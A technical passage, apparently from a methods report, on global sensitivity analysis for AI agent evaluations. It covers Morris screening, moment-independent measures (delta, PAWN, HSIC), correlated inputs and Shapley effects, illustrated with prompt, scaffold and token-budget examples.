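Campolongo and colleagues compared μ* with total-order indices, which also count a factor's interactions. On a function with 20 inputs, μ* from 210 runs was roughly proportional to total-order indices estimated from 21,504 runs. On the function with 12 inputs, μ* from 130 runs agreed well with the exact indices. They then used 570 runs to screen the 56 uncertain inputs of a model of how a sulphur gas from ocean plankton reacts in the atmosphere. Each run took one to five minutes. A separate variance-based analysis found that the 14 weakest inputs, treated as one group, accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of five outputs. This is good evidence for fixing them because it tests their joint effect, the kind of effect that made the usual cut-off fail in the 50-parameter river model.

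A much larger test had similar results for weak inputs but less favourable ones for strong inputs. *Method of Morris effectively reduces the computational demands of global sensitivity analysis* (Herman, Kollat and colleagues, 2013) studied a model of the Blue River basin in Oklahoma with 14 parameters in each of 78 grid cells, or 1,092 in all. The output was the error in simulated river flow over six months. The variance-based analysis took 6,564,000 runs and more than 30,000 computing hours. Morris screening with 20 trajectories took 21,860 runs and about 100 hours, a 300-fold reduction.

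The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.885. Screening reliably identified the most and least sensitive parameters, but Herman and colleagues concluded that it could not reproduce the exact order of the sensitive ones. It also ranked some moderately sensitive parameters far too high. Using five times as many trajectories raised the correlation only to 0.898, so a shortage of runs explained little of the remaining disagreement. *Incorporating deep uncertainty into the elementary effects method* (2016) reports a similar trade-off for a model of Australian land use, where elementary effects found the most influential parameters with little computation, but less accurately than a variance-based method.

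Some disagreement is unavoidable because μ* averages the sizes of effects, while a total-order index averages their squares. Suppose one prompt change always adds 10 points, and another breaks the grader's answer format in a quarter of configurations, lowering the score by 30 points, and has no effect in the rest. The first change has the larger μ* (10 against 7.5), but the second has a total-order index more than twice as large, since its average squared effect is 225 against 100. An evaluator worried about rare large failures should prefer the total-order index.

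For factors with two equally likely levels, the same runs provide both measures:

Ti = (μ² + σ²) / (4·Var(Y))

In the example, this gives 208/260 = 0.80 for the scaffold, 100/260 = 0.38 for the budget and 16/260 = 0.06 for the prompt, the same indices as before. Campolongo and colleagues considered squared effects but chose absolute values because extreme observations distort them less. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) introduced a screening design that, with enough runs, also gives accurate variance-based indices.

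### Categorical factors have no natural step

These tests all used simulators or mathematical functions, so they give no direct evidence about language-model evaluations. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), work on elementary effects assumes inputs that analysts can scale to the range from 0 to 1, usually with equally spaced levels. A scaffold does not fit that description, although a token budget does, as do many of the training settings that machine-learning researchers have screened this way.

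Morris screening handles two scaffolds without difficulty, since the only possible step is the switch from one to the other. With four, the analyst could switch between randomly chosen pairs, but each switch is then as likely as its reverse, so μ is zero however much the scaffolds differ, and σ is large even when there is no interaction. Only μ* or the average squared effect remains useful. Comparing every scaffold with one reference scaffold restores the usual meaning of μ and σ, but the results then depend on the reference, and each extra scaffold needs its own comparison.

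Dividing by the step size can also distort comparisons between factors. A four-level numerical factor has a step of two thirds of its range, so a 6-point change in score becomes an elementary effect of 9, which estimates the change over the full range. A four-level categorical factor, such as the scaffold, has no range to extrapolate over, so the division would inflate its importance by half. The analyst should skip the division for categorical factors and compare plain changes in score.

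Morris trajectories are independent of one another, which helps in agent evaluations, where some runs crash. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a human physiology simulator, computed elementary effects only from steps whose two runs both passed its checks. Under this rule, losing a run removes at most two steps from the analysis. But if the agent caused the crash, the evaluator should score the run as a failure, because dropping it would hide the effect of any factor that causes crashes.

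### Noise in single steps

Shi, Chen and Shang (2019) note in *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* that Morris's method was originally for deterministic simulations. When reruns of a configuration give different scores, every elementary effect contains the noise of two runs. In the worked example, the noise variance is about 23 points squared per run, so the difference between two runs has a noise variance of 46 and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If the noise is roughly normal, its average absolute size is 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 5.4 points. This noise does not average out in μ*, because the absolute values that keep positive and negative effects from cancelling also keep positive and negative errors from cancelling.

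| Factor | True μ* | Expected μ* with noise | True σ | Expected σ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Prompt | 4 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Scaffold | 12 | 13.2 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Budget | 8 | 9.9 | 8 | 10.5 |

A factor with no effect would appear to matter more than the prompt really does, and its σ would suggest strong interactions. As with the total-order indices, a larger sample would not remove the bias. Subtracting 5.4 from every μ* would not fix it either, because noise adds 5.4 points to the irrelevant factor's μ* but only 1.2 to the scaffold's.

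The simplest remedy is to return to the signed mean, μ, in which the errors cancel. Its standard error is σ/√r, and Morris suggested treating a factor as important if μ is more than two standard errors from zero. With ten trajectories, the standard error for the prompt would be 2.1 points, so the prompt, with a true effect of 4, would usually fail the test narrowly. With 20 trajectories, or 80 runs, the standard error falls to 1.5 and the prompt would usually pass.

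Shi and Chen (2017), in *Controlled Morris Method*, call Morris's test a commonsense rule without rigorous justification. With ten trajectories, it would flag about eight of 100 irrelevant factors by chance. Their alternative keeps sampling each factor until the evidence is strong enough to classify it, while limiting the chances of both false alarms and misses. Misses are the more serious error in screening, because nobody studies a discarded factor again. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant by Sohier and colleagues that guards against misses by adding samples only for the factors that look weak.

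The signed mean still misses a factor whose effects cancel, so the evaluator also needs to check the average squared effect, μ² + σ². As in the two-matrix design, the evaluator can estimate the noise from reruns and subtract it. Rerunning each trajectory's first configuration brings the total to r(k + 2) runs. With 20 trajectories, the corrected value for an irrelevant factor would be zero on average, with a standard error of about 21. That is precise enough to detect the scaffold (208) and usually the budget (100), but not the prompt (16). Together, the two checks can detect small steady effects and large erratic ones, but they could miss a small erratic effect.

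Replication makes μ* itself usable. Running every configuration ten times would reduce the irrelevant factor's μ* from 5.4 to 1.7 and bring the prompt's close to its true 4, but it would require ten times as many runs. The sulphur study by Campolongo and colleagues handled randomness this way, averaging 1,000 random simulations for each of its 570 outputs. Few agent evaluations could include that many runs. The documentation of GAMA, a simulation platform, recommends measuring how much the output varies with the random seed before starting any sensitivity analysis, and choosing the number of replications accordingly. *Efficient budget allocation strategies for elementary effects method in stochastic simulation* (Shi and Chen, 2018) derives rules for dividing a fixed number of runs between new starting points and replications.

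### Screening factors in groups

Changing several factors at once reduces the number of steps. Twenty minor wording choices would take 210 runs with ten trajectories, but four groups of five would take 50. The evaluator could then run each configuration four times, for 200 runs, which would halve the contribution of noise to μ*. However, the results don't distinguish between the members of a group, so any group that matters needs a second round.

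Campolongo and colleagues tested grouping on a function with nine inputs in three groups, again with ten trajectories. When one group held all the important inputs, its μ* was 7.9, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 for the others. When each group mixed important and unimportant inputs, the values were 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4. This ranked the second and third groups in the wrong order but correctly showed that all three had similar importance. Their version of the method lets inputs in the same group move in opposite directions. In an AI evaluation, two wording changes in the same group with opposite effects would therefore cancel in some trajectories and reinforce each other in the rest.

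Sequential bifurcation takes grouping further. It starts with all factors in one group, splits any group that has an important effect, and discards the others. In *Simulation Screening and False Discovery Rate Control*, Shi, Shang and Zhang (2016) found that it needed fewer runs than their version of Morris screening when the direction of every effect was known and interactions followed the main effects. However, it cannot screen for interactions, and evaluators rarely know in advance whether a wording change will raise or lower a score.

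### When a balanced design is better

Noise also weakens the main argument for trajectories, which is that they need few runs. Each elementary effect uses only two of a trajectory's k + 1 runs. In a balanced design, each factor is at one level in half the runs and at the other level in the rest, so every run contributes to every average effect. With 20 two-level factors and the example's noise, a balanced design needs about 92 runs to estimate each average effect with a standard error of one point, while Morris screening needs at least 966. For a noise-free simulator, this difference would not matter, because a single step measures a constant effect exactly.

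Iooss and Lemaître recommend classical designs of this kind, such as fractional factorials, when the number of runs is close to the number of inputs. In a small balanced design, however, an interaction between two factors can look like the effect of a third. A trajectory avoids this confusion because it changes one factor at a time. Morris screening is therefore most useful for evaluations with many factors, strong interactions and scores averaged over enough items to make noise small. A repeated grid is still better when there are only a few two-level factors. In the worked example, ten trajectories would take 40 runs, which is enough to run all eight configurations five times each.

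## Moment-independent measures

Variance-based indices describe only a factor's effect on the output's variance. Moment-independent measures compare the output's whole distribution with its distribution when a factor is fixed, so they don't depend on moments (summary numbers such as the mean and variance). Analysts can estimate the common ones, δ, PAWN and HSIC, from runs they already have. These measures add almost nothing for pass-or-fail results, but they can be very informative for costs, run times and other outputs with irregular distributions.

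### When variance misleads

Suppose an agent's runs cost $1 each with one scaffold and $3 with another, except that one run in a thousand loops until it has cost $1,000. If the scaffolds are equally likely, the variance is about 996 squared dollars, nearly all of it from the looping runs. The more expensive scaffold triples the cost of 999 runs in 1,000, yet the first-order index for scaffold choice is 0.001. The estimate is also unstable, because a sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no looping run, in which case the estimated index is 1.

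First-order indices can also fail to distinguish rare, severe harm from slight, constant harm. Suppose a grader rates harm from 0 to 100, and most runs score 0. One prompt wording adds 1 point to every run, while access to a certain tool causes harm of 100 in 1% of runs. Each raises the average by 1 point, so the two factors have the same first-order index, although only the tool is dangerous.

Variance-based indices can also fail to rank factors whose effects multiply. In *Global sensitivity measures from given data*, Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) discuss outputs that are products of independent terms, each with mean zero. Every factor in such a product has a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 1.

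### The area between two distributions

Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, proposed the measure δ. Let fY be the density of the output when all factors vary, and fY|Xi its density with factor i fixed at one setting. The area between the two curves is 0 if they coincide and 2 if they do not overlap at all. δ is half this area, averaged over the settings of the factor:

δi = ½ · E[ ∫ |fY(y) − fY|Xi(y)| dy ]

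The measure lies between 0 and 1, and is zero only when the output is statistically independent of the factor. Its definition does not require the factors to be independent of each other. The values for separate factors need not add up to 1, so they cannot be read as shares of a total.

In the cost example, the scaffold's δ is almost 0.5, because costs of $1 and $3 do not overlap. The maximum for a factor with two equally likely settings is 0.5, since each setting supplies half of the overall distribution. With m equally likely settings, the maximum is 1 − 1/m, so δ can reach 0.75 for a choice among four scaffolds but only 0.5 for a choice between two prompts.

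In the harm example, the wording changes nearly every score, so its δ is about 0.5. The tool changes only 1% of scores, so its δ is 0.005, however severe the harm. The δ of the raw harm score is therefore a poor guide for an evaluator worried about rare disasters. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019), an engineering study, applies δ to whether the output exceeds a failure threshold. With a threshold of 50, the wording's δ falls to zero while the tool's stays at 0.005.

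Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move to turn one distribution into another. In *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance*, Narukawa, Guichard and Takata (2026) moved a bell curve between 0.5 and 10 standard deviations away from a reference curve. δ levelled off as the curves separated, while the Wasserstein distance kept growing almost in proportion to the shift.

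Borgonovo compared δ with variance-based indices on a test function and a risk model. The least important factors were the same under each measure, but the order of the most important ones differed. This suggests that the choice of measure matters more when an evaluator wants to prioritise factors than when they want to discard them.

### Estimating δ from existing runs

Plischke and colleagues estimate δ from any sample of inputs and outputs, without a special design:

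1. Sort the runs by the value of one factor and divide them into classes of about equal size. For a categorical factor, each level is a class.
2. Estimate the density of the output within each class and in the whole sample, usually by replacing every output value with a small bell curve and adding the curves up.
3. Take half the area between each class's density and the overall density, and average over the classes.

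The method uses the same runs for every factor, so, unlike in the two-matrix design, the number of runs does not automatically grow with the number of factors. Plischke and colleagues applied the method to a NASA model of lunar missions with 872 uncertain inputs.

Small samples bias the estimates upwards, because chance differences between a class and the whole sample always add area. Plischke and colleagues added an irrelevant fourth input to the test function from SciPy's manual and used 8,192 runs. The estimates were 0.21 for x1, 0.39 for x2, 0.16 for x3 and 0.06 for the fourth input, which should be zero. The estimate for x3 does reflect its influence, even though its first-order index is exactly zero. The largest estimate is for x2, while x1 has the largest total-order index.

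The bias would be larger in a typical evaluation. With 100 runs, ten equally common score values and an irrelevant factor with two settings, the expected estimate of δ is about 0.12. Reducing it to 0.012 would take 10,000 runs. To correct the bias, Plischke and colleagues suggest either discarding class differences that are not statistically significant or estimating the bias by bootstrapping. An evaluator can also shuffle the factor's labels among the runs many times and recompute δ each time to see what values chance alone produces.

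### Scores with few distinct values

A discrete output needs no smoothing, and half the sum of the absolute differences in probability replaces half the area. If the output is a single pass or fail, the success probability determines the whole distribution, so δ is the average absolute gap between the success rate at each setting and the overall rate. If an agent passes 40% of the time with one scaffold and 80% with another, and the two are equally likely, δ is 0.2. PAWN gives the same number, and HSIC is also a function of these rates, so none of the three measures adds information to a table of success rates.

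Another limit is that δ does not depend on how far scores move. In the worked example with no noise, δ is 0.375 for both the prompt and the scaffold and 0.5 for the budget, even though the scaffold changes the average score by three times as much as the prompt. The prompt's two settings produce scores of 51, 53, 57 and 71 or of 55, 57, 61 and 75, and only 57 appears in both lists. The scaffold's two lists also share only 57. If changing the prompt shifted scores by just 0.01 points, up or down, its two lists would have no scores in common and its δ would rise to 0.5.

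| Treatment of the scores | Prompt | Scaffold | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, no noise | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Bins 50–59, 60–69, 70–79 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Bins 45–54, 55–64, 65–74, 75–84 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 points | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Grouping scores into bins changes the ranking, and moving the bin edges by five points changes it again, putting the prompt first instead of last. Including run-to-run noise gives a more sensible answer. In the last row, we assume normally distributed noise of the size expected from 100 items. This noise makes nearby scores overlap, so a 4-point shift counts for less than a 12-point shift. Smoothing the exact scores with a normal curve of the same width gives identical values, so an analyst who chooses the smoothing width is also choosing how large a shift must be to count.

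Noise lowers δ for every factor that affects the output. The true δ of an irrelevant factor stays at zero under noise, but the two-matrix estimate of its total-order index does not.

### PAWN

Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener introduced PAWN in 2015. It avoids estimating densities by using the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the output is at or below each value. For each class of a factor's values, the analyst finds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the class's function and the overall one. The PAWN index is the mean, median or maximum of these distances. The original version needed specially designed runs, but Pianosi and Wagener's 2018 follow-up, *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis from a generic input-output sample*, removed that requirement.

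In the noise-free worked example, PAWN is 0.25 for the prompt, 0.375 for the scaffold and 0.25 for the budget. It breaks the tie between prompt and scaffold but ties the prompt with the budget.

Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, tested how much the index depends on the analyst's choices. They varied the number of runs from 200 to 2,000, the number of classes from 5 to 20, the summary statistic and the random subsample that represents the overall distribution. PAWN came close to convergence for many inputs at about 2,000 runs, fewer than total-order indices needed, but its values were less reliable. In a function with 20 inputs, the PAWN values of the six inputs that acted only through interactions had a spread that overlapped with that of irrelevant inputs by 75–95%, compared with at most 5% for total-order indices. With up to 4,000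 runs and better settings, PAWN's overlap was still 35–90%.

Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, since total-order indices are meant to capture interactions and PAWN examines one factor at a time. Still, PAWN can miss interactions that matter in evaluations, as can δ and HSIC. Suppose two scaffolds are equally common. Prompt A scores 65 with scaffold 1 and 55 with scaffold 2, while prompt B scores 55 with scaffold 1 and 65 with scaffold 2. Both prompts produce the same distribution of scores, so all three measures are zero for the choice of prompt. Treating prompt and scaffold as a single factor would reveal the effect, but the evaluator has to think of pairing them.

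Puy and colleagues do not advise abandoning PAWN, and they see a role for moment-independent measures when outputs have long tails. The SAFE Toolbox, software that includes PAWN, recommends such measures for outputs that are highly skewed or have several peaks. It adds that users can apply PAWN to just part of the output's range, such as extreme values.

### HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, comes from machine learning. It measures whether pairs of runs with similar factor settings also tend to have similar outputs. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, proposed it for sensitivity analysis. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to any two values. With kernel k for the factor, kernel l for the output, and (X′, Y′) an independent second run,

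HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X,X′)·l(Y,Y′)] + E[k(X,X′)]·E[l(Y,Y′)] − 2·E[ E[k(X,X′)|X] · E[l(Y,Y′)|Y] ]

To estimate it from n existing runs, the analyst makes two n-by-n tables, one of similarities between the runs' factor settings and one of similarities between their outputs. The analyst then adjusts each table so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies matching entries, and averages the products.

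The choice of kernel determines what HSIC can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off along a bell curve, HSIC is zero only when factor and output are independent. With plain multiplication as the kernel, it reduces to the square of the ordinary covariance and misses any change in spread. A kernel based on absolute differences avoids this. For a factor with two settings, HSIC is then proportional to the energy distance between the two sets of scores A and B:

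2·E|A − B| − E|A − A′| − E|B − B′|

In the worked example, the energy distance is 2.5 for the prompt, 13.5 for the scaffold and 6.5 for the budget, which ranks them in the same order as the variance-based indices do. Unlike δ, the energy distance accounts for how far the scores move.

HSIC can work with few runs. On a variant of SciPy's test function, Da Veiga detected x3 with 200 runs, while the total-order indices needed 600 more. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) recommends combining dependence measures with significance tests when there are few runs or many inputs. HSIC is therefore an alternative to Morris screening for evaluators who already have a random sample of configurations.

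HSIC values are harder to interpret than HSIC significance tests. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) explains that standard HSIC cannot be divided into separate effects and interactions the way variance can. Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) point out in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* that adding a factor to a group can lower the group's HSIC, which makes no sense for a measure of total influence.

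### Comparing a language model's answers

Distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA) applies this kind of comparison to text written by a language model. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replaced one word of a prompt at a time with close synonyms. They collected 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each altered one, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured a word's effect as the energy distance between the two sets of embeddings. To test whether an effect could be due to chance, they shuffled the answers between the sets 500 times.

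In a prompt about a legal contract, words such as "agreement" and "California" had large effects, but there was no correct ranking to compare this with. In a medical prompt, none of the five largest word effects was statistically significant, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of stability. They also compared seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open models. Correlations between the models' word rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14.

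Rauba and colleagues conclude that models differ in which words they are sensitive to. But if most words have effects as weak as those in the medical prompt, the word rankings are largely noise and would correlate poorly even between two analyses of the same model. Repeating the analysis on one model with newly sampled answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

DBSA also captures less of the distribution than its name suggests. Its final experiments used cosine distance between embeddings. When each embedding is scaled to length one, this reduces the energy distance to the squared distance between the two average embeddings. A change that made answers more varied without moving their average would therefore score zero. Straight-line distance would avoid this problem, and Rauba and colleagues report that it gave similar word rankings.

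Two other limits matter more for evaluators. DBSA changes one word at a time from a single prompt, so it is a local analysis and cannot detect interactions between words. It also measures changes in meaning instead of correctness, and changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong while barely moving the embedding. A follow-up, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), extends the approach to any change in the prompt. It assumes that if people judge two pairs of answers to be equally similar, the embeddings in each pair are equally far apart.

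### Outputs that suit these measures

Moment-independent measures are most clearly useful for cost and run time, which can range from cents to hundreds of dollars or from seconds to hours. δ and PAWN give the same result for a cost as for its logarithm, so a few extreme runs cannot dominate them. Densities are hard to estimate over such a range, and *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020) uses cumulative distribution functions instead. These also work better with time limits, because every run that hits the limit has the same recorded time and smoothing would blur that spike.

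Moment-independent measures also suit graded harm if the scale has several levels and the evaluator also reports the rate of severe cases. On a scale from 0 to 4, two prompts could both average 2, one because every answer scores 2 and the other because half score 0 and half score 4. The first-order index for the choice of prompt is zero, while δ is 0.5.

HSIC can also use per-item results, because its kernels can compare whole lists. Suppose one scaffold always solves the first 60 of 100 items and another always solves the last 60. Both score 60%, so no measure based on the total score can distinguish them. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the lists of 100 results would detect the difference, and the evaluator could then examine which kinds of task each scaffold fails.

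## Correlated and restricted inputs

Variance-based indices divide the total variance into separate shares only if the factors vary independently, and in AI evaluations they often do not. Larger token budgets tend to accompany more elaborate scaffolds. Many scaffolds support only some models, and some combinations cannot run at all, such as a scaffold that sends screenshots and a text-only model. When two factors vary together, part of the variance cannot be attributed to either one alone, so the analyst must either choose a rule for dividing it or collect runs in which the factors vary separately.

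### Where the dependence comes from

Some inputs are correlated in the systems people use. For example, developers who build elaborate scaffolds may also pay for large budgets. An evaluator who wants to know how much scores will vary in use should keep such correlations in the input distribution.

Other dependence between inputs comes from the choice of runs. On a leaderboard where each developer enters one scaffold with one budget, scaffold and budget can be strongly correlated even if every scaffold would run with every budget. Unfinished agent runs can create the same kind of correlation in a planned grid. Running the missing combinations would remove it, and an analyst who assumes it reflects how the systems are used will get the wrong sensitivity indices. An evaluator can't tell from the scores which kind of dependence is present, and has to ask whether each missing combination could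 run and whether anyone would use it.

Impossible combinations are a harder problem because the score function has no value for them. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the example of a person whose birth date falls after their graduation date, and expresses doubt about any importance measure that relies on such cases. Scholbeck and colleagues note that the space of settings in machine learning can be hierarchical, so that some settings exist only when another has a certain value. For example, the number of retries is a factor only for scaffolds that retry.

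The two-matrix design fails when some combinations of inputs are forbidden, because it creates such combinations by copying one factor's value from one random configuration into another. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe the smallest possible case. A sea turtle's weight depends on whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs, and the two are never both true, so the sex of a turtle carrying eggs cannot vary.

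Excluding a combination can also change the importance of each input over the combinations that remain. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) uses a function of three yes-or-no inputs that is nonzero at only one of the eight combinations. When all eight are possible, each input receives some credit for the function's variation. If the nonzero combination is impossible, the function is always zero and no input receives any credit.

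### The worked example with correlation

Suppose the scaffold and the budget in the worked example have a correlation of 0.6. Each is still at +1 half the time, but they now match in 80% of runs. Both are low in 40% and both high in 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. The prompt stays independent, and the eight scores do not change. For a correlation of ρ, the variance is

Var(Y) = 4 + 36 + 9 + 36ρ + 16(1 − ρ²)

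The term 36ρ appears because a better scaffold and a larger budget now tend to raise the score together. The interaction contributes less than before because X2·X3 is +1 most of the time. With ρ = 0.6, the variance rises from 65 to 80.84. The table includes Shapley effects, explained below, which divide shared variance between factors.

| Index | Correlation | Prompt | Scaffold | Budget | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
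| First-order | 0 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| First-order | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| First-order | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Total-order | 0 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| Total-order | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Total-order | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Shapley effect | 0 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |

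The first-order indices rise because knowing which scaffold a run used now also gives information about its budget. The budget adds 3.6 points to the gap between the two scaffolds' average scores, raising it from 12 points to 15.6. The total-order indices fall because the scaffold rarely varies once the budget is fixed, which leaves little variance for it to explain.

When inputs are correlated, a small total-order index is therefore not enough to show that a factor is unimportant. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) consider an output that equals X1, where a second input, X2, is correlated with X1 but does not enter the model. The total-order index of X1 is 1 − ρ², which is only 0.10 at a correlation of 0.95, even though X1 alone determines the output.

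At a correlation of 1, only four of the eight configurations occur, with scores of 53, 57, 71 and 75. Changing scaffold and budget together adds 18 points. The scaffold, the budget or any mixture of the two could be responsible, because each explanation fits the same four scores, so no index computed from these runs can separate the two factors. The Shapley effects are equal, at 0.48 each, because of the rule for dividing variance. Owen and Prieur prove that any two inputs that determine each other exactly receive equal values, even when the function is 1,000,000·x1 + x2.

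### The Token Efficiency Index

In the worked example, correlation pushes the first-order indices above the total-order ones. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) reports the same pattern in real data and attributes it to correlation. The paper scores 39 organisations from 0 to 100 on how efficiently they spend money on AI models. The score combines three metrics: the share of input read from a cache of already processed text, the cache amortization ratio (the number of times cached text is read per write), and the share of tokens that go to expensive models. For the cache amortization ratio, the paper estimates a first-order index of 0.69 and a total-order index of 0.48.

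Wong and colleagues attribute this ordering to a correlation of −0.30 between the amortization ratio and the cache hit rate. They also write that their estimator samples each metric separately from its own distribution. If so, the sampled metrics are independent, and the calculation does not include the correlation in the data. For independent inputs, the true first-order index cannot exceed the total-order index.

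The correlation also has the wrong sign. Wong and colleagues orient all three metrics so that higher is better. For a linear score that rises with two metrics, the formulas in Iooss and Prieur show that a correlation of −0.30 would make the first-order index smaller than the total-order index, unless one metric's effect was more than about six times the other's. The two metrics' estimated total-order indices, 0.48 and 0.41, do not suggest such a large difference.

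Estimation error is a more likely cause. The three total-order estimates, 0.48, 0.41 and 0.26, add up to 1.15. With independent inputs, the excess over 1 is an upper limit on the share of variance due to interactions, so if these estimates are accurate, the true first-order index of the amortization ratio should lie between 0.33 and 0.48. The value of 0.69 also conflicts with the hit rate's total-order index of 0.41, because it would leave only 0.31 for everything else.

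Wong and colleagues give no sample size or confidence interval for the indices. Their scores are bunched near the top of the scale, with 36 of the 39 organisations above 90. A few low scores may account for most of the variance, which would make the estimates unstable. A programming error is also possible. Random noise in the score is a poor explanation because it would lower the first-order index and raise the total-order one. Repeating the calculation with a larger sample would be a simple check.

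Correlation does matter for what these indices mean. Even perfect estimates would describe imaginary organisations whose three metrics are unrelated.

### Grouping factors

The simplest response to correlation is to treat the scaffold and the budget as a single factor with four settings. At a correlation of 0.6, the pair's index is 0.95 and the prompt's is 0.05. Grouping assumes only that the groups are independent of one another. It also reduces the number of runs in the two-matrix design to N × (number of groups + 2). Copying the pair as a unit avoids forbidden combinations within it. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that grouping has been an important topic in sensitivity analysis for decades but has only recently become relevant in machine learning.

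Iooss and Prieur object that analysts may need an index for each input, but this depends on the decision. A company choosing between complete agent products can't choose the scaffold and token budget separately, so a joint index suits its decision. A joint index doesn't help a developer decide whether to improve the scaffold or pay for more tokens, because it doesn't separate their effects.

### Generalized decompositions

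Another approach still splits the score function into terms. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that this decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are dependent, so the analyst needs an additional rule. As Owen and Prieur describe, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur proposed in 2012 that each interaction term must be uncorrelated with the separate terms for its own factors, but that the separate terms may be correlated with each other.

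In the worked example, this rule leaves the terms 2·X1, 6·X2 and 3·X3 unchanged and changes the interaction to 4·(X2·X3 − ρ). The scaffold and budget terms have variances of 36 and 9, and their covariance adds 21.6 to the total variance at a correlation of 0.6. Giving each factor half of this 21.6 produces indices of 0.05 for the prompt, 0.58 for the scaffold, 0.24 for the budget and 0.13 for the interaction. These sum to 1 and, unlike Shapley effects, show the interaction separately.

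However, the indices can be negative. Suppose developers compensate for weak scaffolds with larger budgets, so the correlation is −0.6. The budget's share of the covariance is then −10.8, which outweighs its own variance of 9, so its index is −0.05. A factor with no effect would have an index of 0 and rank above the budget, which Owen and Prieur consider a conceptual flaw.

The method also assumes that the distribution has no holes, meaning that settings that occur separately must also occur together with at least some minimum relative frequency. A scaffold and model that cannot run together violate this assumption. On a complete grid, the calculation requires no runs beyond those needed for the average scores.

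### Shapley effects

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule in game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. Art Owen applied it to the variance explained by independent inputs in 2014. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016), Song, Nelson and Staum extended the analysis to dependent inputs and found that first-order and total-order indices can mislead even when used together.

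Let v(u) = Var(E[Y | Xu]) / Var(Y), the share of the variance in Y explained by knowing the factors in a set u. The calculation has three steps.

1. Put the factors in some order and reveal them one at a time.
2. Record how much each factor adds to v when it is revealed.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average each factor's additions.

In the worked example, the prompt always adds 4 squared points of variance, so only the order of the other two inputs matters. At a correlation of 0.6, if the scaffold is revealed first, it explains 60.84 and the budget adds 16. If the budget is revealed first, it explains 43.56 and the scaffold adds 33.28. Averaged over the two orders, the scaffold accounts for 47.06 and the budget for 29.78, or 0.58 and 0.37 of the total variance.

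Adding a factor never lowers the variance explained, and the additions sum to the total variance in every order. The method also works when some combinations of inputs are impossible, so it can compare even the turtle's sex with its eggs. According to Owen and Prieur, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable factors must receive equal shares, a factor that never adds anything must receive nothing, and when two games are combined, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate games.

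With independent factors, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total-order indices. Plischke (2022) shows that it is their exact average if no interaction involves more than two factors. With dependent factors, the Shapley effect can fall outside this range, so analysts cannot use the two indices as limits. In an example from Iooss and Prieur, which uses the function X1 + X2·X3, the Shapley effect of X3 exceeds both of X3's other indices when the correlation between X1 and X3 is between about 0.66 and 0.77.

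Shapley effects also cannot distinguish interaction from dependence, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* notes. The budget's effect of 0.37 includes parts of both, and an evaluator needs other measures to separate them.

### What Shapley effects cost to estimate

Eight factors have 40,320 possible orders, so analysts usually sample orders at random. Iooss and Prieur applied the random-order algorithm of Song and colleagues to a simulator of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs. The algorithm required about 300,000 evaluations, but they could run the real simulator only 500 times, so they fitted a surrogate model to those runs and evaluated it instead. The algorithm in Goda (2020), *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, requires only N(k+1) runs for k factors, or 9,000 for eight factors with N = 1,000.

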